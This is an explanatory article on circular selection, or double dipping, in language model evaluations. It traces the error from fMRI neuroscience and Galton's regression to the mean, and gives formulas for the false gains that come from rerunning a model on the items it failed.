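# Selecting and measuring on the same data in language model evaluations

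## What makes an evaluation of a language model circular?

Circular selection is a measurement error in which researchers use the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it. Any set of test results contains some luck. If luck helped determine which questions, prompts or models the researchers picked, and they compute the reported figure from the same results, the effect looks larger than it is, and sometimes there is no effect at all. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about this error in 2009, calling it "double dipping". It takes much the same form in language model evaluations.

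### From items to a score

A behavioral evaluation measures a language model by what it writes, not by how it works inside. The evaluator starts with a set of items, each consisting of a question or task and its scoring rule, such as a multiple-choice question and its answer key, or a bug in a program and the automatic checks that a repair must pass. The evaluator puts each question or task into a prompt, the full text that the model receives, which may also include instructions or worked examples. The scoring rule turns the model's answer into a number, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the average over all items is the score. When there is no fixed key, as with essays, a second language model often grades the answers.

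The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government evaluators, describes the same steps in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers. Evaluators decide which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the output. Someone who has already seen results can let them influence any of these decisions.

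### Two kinds of noise

Repeating an evaluation usually changes the score because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a set of probabilities. The same model can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. This variation is called generation noise. Evaluators can set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable.

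Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between runs of coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files. They ran twelve configurations ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the gap. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then diverged over whether to "search" for a piece of code or "check" the source. One run put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the other solved the task.

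Item-sampling noise comes from the choice of questions. A test of 100 questions is a sample from a much larger stock that the evaluator could have used, and the model would have scored a little higher or lower on another 100. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no generation noise. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, always giving the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. With a different draw of questions, each total would typically shift by about five, so the two-point lead is poor evidence that one model is better.

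The two kinds of noise add up, but they need different remedies. Asking each question many times and averaging the answers reduces generation noise but not item-sampling noise, because the questions stay the same. When Wang compared pairs of models over many tests, generation noise was usually the larger of the two.

Whether item-sampling noise matters depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy is weak. Most people who quote a score mean generalized accuracy.

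### Running the failures again

Retesting a model on only the items it failed can show a false improvement, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose that out of 1,000 items, a model always gets 400 right, always gets 200 wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 400 each time it tries. On the first run, it will get about 600 right and 400 wrong. If we then rerun the same model on only those 400 failures, it will again fail the 200 it always gets wrong, but it will get about half of the other 200 right. Accuracy on the selected items will rise from 0 to about 25%.

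An evaluator who had rewritten the prompt between the two runs, or trained the model for another week, would naturally credit the 25-point gain to that work. But the model does worse on the 600 items it got right in the first run, getting only about 500 of them right the second time. Over all 1,000 items, the score is about 600 in both runs. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of things chosen for an extreme noisy score to score closer to the average when measured again.

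Real agents also fail some tasks on one run and pass them on the next. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate web page controls such as sliders and menus, and ran one of them, GPT-5 mini working from screenshots, twice on 278 tasks. The agent passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. This means it passed 24 of the 132 tasks (18%) that it had failed the first time, and failed 24 that it had passed.

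The more times a model retries a task it failed, the more likely it is to succeed at least once. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five, so it would have solved about 28% of the tasks it failed at first within four more attempts. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range coding model attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. So in any single run, all but one of its failures were on scenarios it passed in other runs.

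Retesting with a newer version of a model gives the same pattern, mixed with real change. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that accuracy mostly rose on items where the old version scored low and mostly fell on items where it scored high. Regression to the mean accounts for those opposite shifts, but it doesn't explain why one model family got worse in physics and another in law, because regression alone gives no reason to expect a decline in one subject rather than another.

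A model may also be trained between the two measurements. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict what short computer programs print. The exam was 889 programs that the untrained model had failed to answer in four attempts. After one round of training, four separately trained copies scored, on average, about 12 percentage points higher on this exam than the untrained model. Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without regard to the untrained model's answers. The score on this exam was 8.3% before the first round of training and 8.7% after it, a gain indistinguishable from zero.

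Schröder also used the fresh exam to see where accuracy had changed. It fell by 37 points on the items that the untrained model had answered correctly and rose by 3.8 points on those it had missed. The untrained model had missed about eleven items for every one it answered correctly, so the two changes nearly cancel. Schröder calls this "the signature of regression to the mean".

The luck came from training rather than generation noise. Two runs of the untrained model under the exam's settings agreed on every item, but copies that Schröder retrained on identical data with a different random seed disagreed with the originals on 90 to 144 items of the fresh exam, although their average accuracy matched. Rerunning the untrained model would therefore not have revealed this variation. The fresh exam also covered more kinds of program than the old one, so selection may not explain the whole gap.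 Later rounds of training brought real gains, up to 16.7%.

### How to recognize it

Circular selection means choosing what to measure with data whose noise also enters the reported measurement. A reader can check a study for this by asking whether the researchers would have chosen different items, prompts or models if the noise had been different, and whether that same noise enters the number they report. If the answer to both questions is yes, the study is circular.

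Suppose an evaluator tests a model only on chemistry questions because the client sells laboratory software. The scores may be very noisy, but the evaluation is not circular, because the evaluator would have chosen chemistry whatever the scores were.

The 400 failures in the example are a subtler case. The choice of items depended on the first run's luck, but the second run used new answers, so its 25% is a fair estimate of how often the model gets those 400 items right. The first run's score of zero is misleading because the items were chosen using that same run, and the "improvement" is circular because it subtracts that zero from the 25%. It would be correct to report only the second run and describe the items as ones the model had failed once.

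Generating new answers to the same items is not always enough. Suppose an engineer tries fifty prompts on 100 items (the selection set), picks the prompt with the highest score, and reruns it on the same items. The rerun removes the advantage the prompt got from generation noise, but not any advantage it got from happening to suit those items. To make a claim about questions of this kind in general, the engineer needs a held-out set, which is data used only to measure the chosen prompt and not to choose it.

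Something similar seems to have happened with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used multiple-choice test MMLU. MMLU-Pro's builders used several models' answers to filter out questions. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) scored five of those models on the original MMLU questions that remained, using different runs from the ones used for filtering. Relative to their scores on all the MMLU questions, the five did 1.68 points worse on the remaining questions than models of similar accuracy that were not used in the filtering. The gap appeared even in these different runs, as one would expect if the filter had kept questions that were hard for those five models in particular. On MMLU-Pro's own questions, which offer up to ten options, the estimate was similar at 1.57 points, but the evidence is weaker because about one in seven comparison groups of uninvolved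 models showed a gap as large.

### Contamination, self-judging and multiple testing

Circular selection is different from contamination, in which test items leak into a model's training data, though people often confuse the two. A contaminated model may answer the questions correctly every time the test is repeated because it was trained on them, so its score is too high even without luck. Evaluators usually guard against contamination by keeping the test secret. For example, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a program that tests models on hidden data in a sealed environment. Secrecy does not prevent circular selection, because an evaluator can still run fifty models on a secret test, pick the top one and report its winning score, including whatever part of it was due to luck.

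Attempts to remove contamination can themselves introduce selection. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) examines the practice of detecting and discarding suspect items. Detectors miss some leaked items, which keeps the score too high, and cause some clean ones to be discarded, so the remaining items may no longer represent the original test.

The term "circularity" is also used for a different problem, which arises when a model grades its own output. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), writing about search engines in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, use it for cases where the grader's signal leaks into the system under test. When they used a language model both to reorder search results and to grade the reordered results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1, while human assessors scored the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. The high scores come from a preference shared by the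 reordering and the grading, not from chance, so they would recur if the grading were repeated.

The answer key can create the same kind of dependence. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined a multilingual test whose key was partly copied from the outputs it was used to score. One annotator's outputs had an advantage of 2.83 points on the full data. On the 135 prompts where the key was copied from neither annotator, the advantage was −0.09 points, as expected if self-scoring caused the advantage, but the uncertainty range of about −4.5 to +4.5 was too wide to settle the question. A better key would address this problem but not the one in the 1,000-item example, where all the scoring was correct.

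Multiple testing without correction is the problem most similar to circular selection. If an engineer compares twenty useless prompts with the old one, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of looking significant by accident, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A stricter significance threshold lowers the chance of a false winner, but it doesn't remove the luck that made the winner's score the highest. Statisticians call this excess the winner's curse, and its expected size depends on the noise and the number of candidates. Circular selection can also happen with a single hypothesis. Rerunning the failures involves only one comparison, and the rise from 0 to 25% on 400 items would pass almost any threshold.

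### What people select

In work on language models, six kinds of thing are open to circular selection:

1. Items. A benchmark builder drops the questions that certain models find easy, then compares those models with others on the questions that remain.
2. First answers. A researcher keeps only the questions that a model got wrong the first time, or only those it got right, asks it to think again, and counts how many answers change.
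3. Prompts. An engineer tries many wordings and reports the best one's score on the items that picked it out. NAAIMES tells evaluators to do this tuning on separate data, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out what a model can do.
4. Models. A laboratory trains several versions and publishes the top version's score, or a reader takes the score at the head of a leaderboard as the leader's true level.
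5. Words or tokens. An analyst searches a collection of texts for the words that best separate machine writing from human writing, then reports how well those words separate the same texts.
6. Error patterns. A reviewer reads through a model's failures, notices that many of them involve dates, and reports the failure rate on date questions from that same run.

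## What did neuroscience learn from using the same data twice?

Circular selection became a common problem in neuroscience because brain scanners produce far more measurements than anyone can report. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby nerve cells. Each image contains tens or hundreds of thousands of small blocks called voxels, and the scanner measures each one every few seconds.

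Suppose researchers want to find a part of the brain that responds more to faces than to houses. They show volunteers both kinds of picture, compare the readings in every voxel, and keep the voxels that responded more to faces. They call these voxels a region of interest, average the readings within it, and publish a bar chart in which the bar for faces is taller. The region may really respond more to faces, but some voxels qualified only because noise raised their readings for faces. Because the chart uses those same readings, the noise also raises the bar for faces.

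### Finding patterns in random numbers

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how large the error can be. They used scans of volunteers who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They trained a simple program on the odd-numbered scanning runs to identify, from the activity in one area of the brain, which kind of object a person was seeing and which judgment the person was making. They then tested it on the even-numbered runs. The test was unsound because they had already used all the runs to choose the voxels, as many labs did, keeping any voxel whose readings differed clearly between two conditions.

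The program appeared to identify both the kind of object and the judgment more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kriegeskorte and colleagues then put random numbers through the same steps and got equivalent results. This check is a null run, which applies the whole pipeline, including selection, to data that cannot contain the effect.

When they chose the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, still significantly above chance, but accuracy for the judgment fell to chance. The finding about the kind of object had been real but exaggerated and the finding about the judgment had been false, but readers could not have told this from the original scores.

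Separating the training runs from the test runs did not help, because the researchers had already used both to choose the voxels. Hanson (2022), in *The Failure of Blobology*, complains that "double dipping" is only a new name for testing a program on its own training data, which statisticians had long warned against. The logic is the same, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues also say, but they knew of no neuroscience paper that had openly tested a program on its training data. Researchers made the error earlier, when choosing voxels, where it was harder to see.

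Their second demonstration used stricter selection. They simulated a brain in which a block of 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D, and added noise. To locate the block, they looked for voxels that responded more to A than to D, correcting properly for the number of voxels tested. They found the right place, but voxels at the edges were more likely to be included if noise had raised their readings for A. They then compared A with B inside the region, using the same data. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, although the true difference was zero and a sound test would have given about five.

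Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 were wrong. The distorted figure may have been a side result in some, and the count doesn't measure how large the distortions were. They suggested that the practice had spread partly because circularity "beautifies results", which makes a paper more attractive to its authors and to journals.

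### The independence rule

Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow selection as long as the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect being tested is absent. If there were no effect, knowing which voxels the researchers chose should not help predict the result. A region chosen from an anatomical picture of the brain meets this condition because noise in the activity readings cannot influence the choice.

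It is harder to justify using the same readings for both steps. Researchers might select voxels with a large total response, A + B, and then test the difference, A − B. The total seems to carry no information about the difference, but that depends on how much data each condition has. If a single reading has noise variance σ², the readings are independent, and there are n_A readings of A and n_B of B, then the covariance between the noise in the sum and the noise in the difference is

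σ²/n_A − σ²/n_B.

This is zero only if n_A equals n_B. With 80 readings of A and 20 of B, the average for B is noisier, so a voxel is more likely to be selected because noise raised its B average than because noise raised its A average. Among the selected voxels, A − B then comes out too low even if the two conditions have the same effect. In fMRI, readings taken close together also resemble each other, so a small bias can remain even when n_A equals n_B.

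If researchers cannot show independence, Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise them to split the data, for example by selecting voxels with the odd-numbered runs and measuring with the even-numbered ones. Cross-validation wastes less data because it repeats the split until every run has served as test data, but researchers must choose the voxels again for each split. They can also avoid selection by reporting results for the whole brain, corrected for the number of tests. As a last resort, they can publish the circular result and label it as circular.

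### Correlations above the ceiling

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues looked at studies that reported how closely activity in some part of the brain tracked a trait across people, as a correlation between −1 and 1. One study of 13 people found a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one region and how distressed people felt at being left out of a game. Another reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

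Vul and colleagues argued that such figures were higher than the instruments allowed. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2),

where reliability is how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. They put the reliability of personality questionnaires at 0.8 at best and that of fMRI readings at about 0.7. Even a perfect relationship should then show up, on average, as √0.56, or roughly 0.75. (They used 0.74 as their limit.) A single study can exceed this by luck, but many did.

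To find out why, they wrote to the researchers behind 55 articles and got answers about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had computed the correlation separately in each voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with pure noise, giving each of ten imaginary people a random personality score and 10,000 random voxels. With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation above about 0.7 to reach the 1% significance level they used. Dozens of voxels do so by chance, and their average correlation must be at least that high. The result was a correlation of about 0.8 and a convincing scatter plot. They got a similar result from real data by searching 3,315 New York stocks for those that correlated with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, over ten trading days. The stocks they kept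 had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

Selection can also create a false difference between groups. One study of jealousy reported that activity in the insula, a brain region, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. But the researchers had chosen the exact spot because the correlation there was high in men. That choice could have inflated the men's figure by favoring chance variation, but it did not bias the women's. A second region, chosen for its correlation in women, showed the reverse pattern. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced both contrasts.

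### Real effects, inflated sizes

The article had circulated before publication under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and it provoked strong replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended the studies' method as a valid single step. They argued that the researchers had tested the whole brain for voxels whose correlation with the trait was reliably different from zero, and that the correlations reported afterwards only described the result of that test. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, said that Vul et al. had overstated their argument and that the field already knew its main points.

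Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noted in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* that neither reply disputed that the printed correlations were too high. They accepted that a properly corrected search of the whole brain can establish that some correlation exists. But they found that several studies had misapplied one common correction, a rule that counted any cluster of ten neighboring voxels as real. With the settings of one such study, pure noise would produce a qualifying cluster almost every time. They said most of the literature did not make this mistake.

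The inflated sizes mattered when researchers used them for more than description. Vul and colleagues quoted a 2005 paper in which Lieberman and others reported that activity in one brain region explained 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, while a questionnaire explained 16%. Only the 74% came from selected voxels, so the comparison was unfair to the questionnaire.

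The two sides also disagreed about how large the inflation was. Lieberman and colleagues compared the average circular correlation with the average from studies that had kept selection and measurement apart, and found a modest gap. That comparison is weak evidence because the other studies' correlations were also likely to be high. With small samples, only a high correlation is significant, and significant results are easier to publish. In the one reanalysis that Vul and colleagues knew of, Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford recomputed a circular correlation of about 0.81 with cross-validation and got about 0.56. The variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell by about half, from 66% to 31%, but a single case cannot show what is typical. Of the 78 correlations in the survey that exceeded 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses.

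### Neurons that move in opposite directions

Circular selection can happen even without thousands of voxels. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) describe an experiment that records the firing rates of a set of neurons before and after an intervention. The average rate doesn't change. The researchers notice that some neurons sped up and others slowed down, so they divide the neurons by their baseline firing rate. They find that the slow group sped up and the fast group slowed down, with a statistically significant difference between the groups.

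An invented example shows how this can happen when the intervention does nothing. Suppose every neuron fires 10 times a second, and each recording is 2 too high or 2 too low at random. At baseline, half the neurons read 8 and half read 12, and the researchers label them slow and fast. The second recording has new random errors, so both groups average 10. The "slow" neurons appear to have gained 2 and the "fast" ones to have lost 2, although no neuron changed. Real neurons differ in their firing rates, which makes the false change smaller but doesn't remove it. This is the same regression to the mean that occurs when a language model's failures are rerun.

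A second baseline recording solves the problem. The researchers sort the neurons by the first recording and measure the change from the second. In the invented example, both groups average 10 in the second baseline and after the intervention, so the false change disappears. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend using separate data this way, and suggest that reviewers ask for a simulation to check whether noise alone would give the same result.

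They also warn against correlating each neuron's final firing rate with its change from baseline, a related analysis that involves no groups. The final rate is part of the change, so the two are correlated even in noise. If the baseline and final rates are independent noise with equal spread, the expected correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

### Participants chosen for seeing nothing

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also counted grouping people by their performance on a task as selection. Psychologists often do this when they study unconscious perception. They flash a word too briefly for most people to see, then measure whether it still affects behavior, for example by speeding up the response to a related word. A separate test measures whether each participant could see the flashed word. Some usually can, so the researchers analyze only the participants who scored no better than chance on that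 test.

In *Regressive research* (2017), David Shanks argued that regression to the mean undermines this design. Suppose everyone in a study can see a little and would get 60% right in the long run on a test where guessing gives 50%. If each person answers 40 questions, about 13% of people will score 50% or less through bad luck. The researchers keep these people as their "unaware" group, but if the group took the test again, it would average 60%.

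The claim that the participants were unaware is flawed because it relies on the same scores used to select them. They may have responded to what they consciously saw, so any conclusion about unconscious perception fails, even if the effect on behavior is real and was measured fairly. Selecting test items by a language model's first answer carries the same risk.

### Practice since 2009

A committee on best practices at the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, the main professional society for brain imaging, has stressed the problem of double dipping. A 2022 memory study, *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, cites that advice as a reason for searching the whole brain for connected regions instead of examining only those that had become more active. The choice affected the results, because the most active regions were almost entirely absent from the networks the search found.

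Other researchers still select regions with the same data but now explain why they think it is safe. *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information*, a 2019 study, includes "a note on circularity". The researchers chose regions where fMRI readings carried information about what a person was seeing or hearing, then correlated that information with the strength of certain brain waves. They argued that this could bias the result only if the brain waves also carried such information, and reported moderate evidence that the waves did not. The independence rule calls for this kind of argument, but the argument is only as strong as the evidence that the waves lack this information.

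Examples like these show that researchers know about the problem, but they don't show how often researchers avoid it. In *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, Alexis Makin (not Tamar Makin, who wrote about the neurons), Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022) reviewed a decade of their own experiments at the University of Liverpool on how the brain responds to symmetrical pictures. They record electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and had sometimes decided which electrodes to analyze after seeing the data. They redid the analyses with three fixed sets of electrodes to find out how much this had helped them.

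The basic response to symmetry was robust to the choice of electrodes. Of 249 average responses, between 169 and 177 were significant with each set. Differences between experimental conditions, which are often the main finding of a paper, were less robust. Of 40 such effects, 38 were significant with the original electrodes, but only 35, 33 and 29 with the fixed sets. Some of the drop to 29 is probably because that set covered a wide area where the response was weaker. But the set that gave 35 picked up a stronger average response than the original electrodes did, so a weaker signal can't explain the three effects lost there.

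In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks in about a decade. This is much larger than the number Kriegeskorte and colleagues found, but it is not a later count of double dipping, because most of it reflects a different problem. Rubinov distinguishes their subject, circular analysis of noise, from his own, circular analysis of knowledge. In the second kind, researchers present a supposedly new property of the brain as important because it beats a weak comparison, when it follows from facts already known. Rubinov's joke example is "cosmicity", the brain's resemblance to the universe. Both have billions of connected parts, so the brain would score high on cosmicity in every new dataset. Fresh data would therefore not expose this problem, as they do a lucky selection.

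### The dead salmon and its AI counterpart

The best-known cautionary tale in brain imaging is about failing to correct for multiple tests, which is a different error from using the same data twice. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that appeared to respond. They had tested a great many voxels, and Makin and Orban de Xivry note that none remained active after the standard corrections. The analysis would have become circular if someone had then used the same scan to report how strongly those voxels responded.

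*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. It describes a null run on BERT, an early language model, with its trained weights replaced by random ones so that it retained nothing from training. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for parts of its internal activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. Without correcting for multiple tests, they found some.

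The paper sorts such failures into four kinds. Only one, estimation error, is close to circular selection. It includes chance variation between datasets and the missing correction in the BERT example. The paper also warns that searching a larger set of possible explanations makes it more likely that a false one will fit the data by chance. This is a selection problem, and measuring the chosen explanation on new data would help expose it.

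Another of the four is measuring something other than what researchers claim to measure, which new data would not fix. In a second experiment, the researchers trained simple programs, called probes, to predict from BERT's internal activity whether a review was positive. They scored the probes on sentences not used in training, so memorizing answers could not raise the scores. Probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. Information about the words in a sentence can survive a pass through random layers, so a probe can succeed even if the model has learned nothing about reviews, and it is a mistake to treat that success as evidence of learning.

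The other two kinds are explanations that fit poorly even at their best and cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper treats the last as the deepest problem, and illustrates it with a tiny network that copies its input to its output along two parallel paths, either of which would be enough. One researcher could say that the first path produces the output and another that the second does, and both would predict every output correctly, however many inputs they tried. They would have to interfere with the paths one at a time to find out that the network uses both.

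## How large is the false effect, and what sets its size?

The false effect grows with the share of noise in the scores and with how extreme the selected scores are. The arithmetic comes from Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist who compared the heights of parents and their adult children.

### Galton's families

For *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Galton collected the heights of 930 adult children and their 205 sets of parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, and averaged each couple into a "mid-parent". The average height was 68¼ inches. Children of tall couples were above the average and children of short couples were below it, but by only about two-thirds as much as their mid-parents. If a mid-parent was 3 inches above the average, the children were about 2 inches above it.

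*Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (Senn, 2011) treats regression as a statistical effect rather than a genetic one. It appears when someone selects on one of two imperfectly correlated quantities and then looks at the other. Galton thought that remote ancestors, whose average height was ordinary, diluted the parents' contribution to a son's height. But when he read his table in the other direction, men who were 3 inches above average had mid-parents only about 1 inch above it. Dilution cannot explain this, because sons do not contribute to their parents' height.

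Both of Galton's fractions come from the same formula. To get the expected deviation in the second quantity, multiply the deviation in the first by

slope = covariance of the two quantities / variance of the quantity used to select.

The slope is the covariance of the two heights, which measures how much they vary together, divided by the variance of the height used for selection. The covariance is the same in both directions, but mid-parent heights have half the variance of individual heights because each is an average of two people. Selecting on individuals instead of mid-parents therefore doubles the denominator, and the slope falls from two-thirds to one-third.

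### From a score to an expected true value

In a test, the two quantities are a score and the true value behind it:

score = true value + noise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits a language model's score on a question in this way. The true value is the average score the model would get over endless attempts at that question, and the noise averages zero. If the noise is also independent of the true values, the variance of the scores is the sum of the two variances. The covariance between scores and true values is just the variance of the true values, because the noise has nothing in common with them. Dividing this covariance by the variance of the scores gives a slope that test theorists call reliability:

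reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise).

The expected true value is then

mean + reliability × (score − mean).

If the true values and the noise are both normally distributed, this is exact at every score. With a reliability of 1 there is no noise, and the score stands. With a reliability of 0 the score carries no information, and the best guess is the mean. The expected inflation is the part of the deviation that the formula removes:

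(1 − reliability) × (score − mean).

Senn simulated two blood pressure readings for each of 1,000 people who received no treatment. Both sets of readings averaged close to 90, and the correlation between them was just under 0.8. This correlation is the reliability, because the two readings share only the person's true value. On the first reading, 285 people were above 95, the usual threshold for high blood pressure. With a normal distribution of this spread, such a group averages about 100, so the formula predicts a fall of slightly more than 0.2 × 10, or 2 points. On the second reading, the group's average did fall by slightly more than 2 points. A doctor who called back only those 285 people would have seen an improvement that no treatment had caused.

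The estimated size of the false effect depends on which mean the evaluator regresses toward. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, points out that a person has as many expected true values as there are groups the person belongs to. Suppose a model averages 80% on a whole test but 40% on its geometry questions, the reliability is 0.5 in both cases, and the model fails a geometry question. Its expected success rate on that question is 40% if we regress toward the mean of the whole test, and 20% if we regress toward the geometry mean. An evaluator who reruns every failed question on the test should expect an average success rate of 40%, or 20% if rerunning only the failed geometry questions.

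Regression to the mean does not require normal data, as Shanks notes in *Regressive research*, but without normality the relationship may not be a straight line. A more general rule, Tweedie's formula, assumes only that the noise is normal. If scores are scaled so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then

expected true value = score + slope of log p(score),

where p(score) describes how common each score is. Suppose the candidates form a poor cluster and a good one. A score just below the good cluster sits where scores become more common as they rise, so the slope is positive and the formula moves the estimate up, away from the overall mean. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines this correction for the largest of many estimates. Geneticists use it when they search large numbers of gene variants for the strongest effects, according to *Review and further developments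 in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*. It needs no knowledge of the true values, but it does need enough scores to estimate the slope, which a comparison of ten prompts cannot supply.

### Items that a model gets right or wrong

A single attempt at an item gives a score of 0 or 1, so the noise is far from normal. The straight-line formula still works exactly, because there are only two possible scores and a line can pass through any two points. For items the model failed once, the expected success rate on a rerun is

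mean × (1 − reliability).

In the earlier 1,000-item example, the mean was 0.6, so single scores had a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The true success rates (1 for 400 items, 0 for 200 and 0.5 for 400) had a variance of 0.14. The reliability was therefore 0.14/0.24, or 0.58, and the formula gives 0.6 × 0.42 ≈ 0.25, which matches the 25% that the rerun produced.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports the reliability of language models that search the web, most of them run 64 times on each question. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 averaged 77% with a reliability of 0.50, and GPT-4o averaged 64% with a reliability of 0.74. From these figures, if each model were rerun on the questions it failed in a single run, GPT-5 should pass about 39% of them and GPT-4o only 17%, so the better model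 would show the larger false improvement.

Low reliability doesn't always make the rerun rate high. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of tasks that need tools and several steps, GPT-4o had a reliability of only 0.30, but its expected success rate after one failure is under 5% because it regresses toward a mean accuracy of only 6.6%. Selecting its successes would create a larger false effect, since their score would fall from 100% to about 35% on a rerun.

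After several attempts at each item, the expected rate depends on the whole spread of difficulties. Statisticians often describe this spread with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), in which items with a true success rate p occur in proportion to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

With a = b = 1, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally common. When a and b are below 1, more items have success rates near 0 or 1, meaning the model gets them nearly always wrong or nearly always right.

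Now suppose the model gets an item right s times in K independent attempts. The probability of that record is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(K−s). Multiplying this by the expression above gives the spread of true success rates among items with that record, which is again a beta distribution, Beta(a + s, b + K − s). The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), so the expected success rate on the next attempt is

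(a + s) / (a + b + K).

If items' success rates follow a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, an item's expected success rate after testing is its share of right answers after adding *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones to its record. After one failure, the expected rate is 1/3 if the distribution is uniform (*a* = *b* = 1). Under Beta(0.2, 0.2), where the model gets most items nearly always right or nearly always wrong, it is 0.2/1.4, or 1/7. After ten failures in ten attempts, the expected rate under the uniform distribution is still 1/12.

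| Failures, with no successes | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| 5 | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| 10 | 8% | 5% | 2% |

This is the reliability formula in another form. The reliability of one attempt is 1/(a + b + 1), which is 1/3 for uniform difficulties. Miller gets the same 1/3 from the variances, which are 1/12 for the true success rates and 1/6 for the noise.

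Wang proposes Beta(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's overall accuracy. Here a + b = 1, so the reliability is always 1/2, and on a rerun a model should pass the items it failed at half its overall rate. The curve fitted well when Wang pooled the answers of models with similar accuracy, with some exceptions. Stronger models were more polarized between items, every model failed some of the same questions, and models that guessed on multiple-choice tests had about the same chance of being right on every question. The web page agent in ComponentBench passed 52.5% of tasks, so by this rule it should have passed 26% of its failures on a rerun. It passed 18%, which implies a reliability of about 0.65.

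Predictions for items with many failures are more sensitive to the assumed shape of the distribution of success rates. In the 1,000-item example, an item the model passes half the time has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing ten times in a row, so almost all the items that fail all ten attempts are ones the model can never pass. Their expected success rate on the eleventh attempt is 0.1%, whereas a beta distribution with the same mean and reliability gives 4%.

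Averaging several runs raises reliability, because n runs divide the variance of the noise by n. If one run has reliability R, the average of n runs has reliability

nR / (1 + (n − 1)R).

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a target reliability of 0.8 for averaged runs to calculate how many runs are enough to compare agent configurations. Mustahsan and colleagues found reliabilities on GAIA ranging from 0.30 to 0.77. Ranking questions by difficulty to the 0.8 standard would take ten runs at the lowest of these reliabilities and two at the highest.

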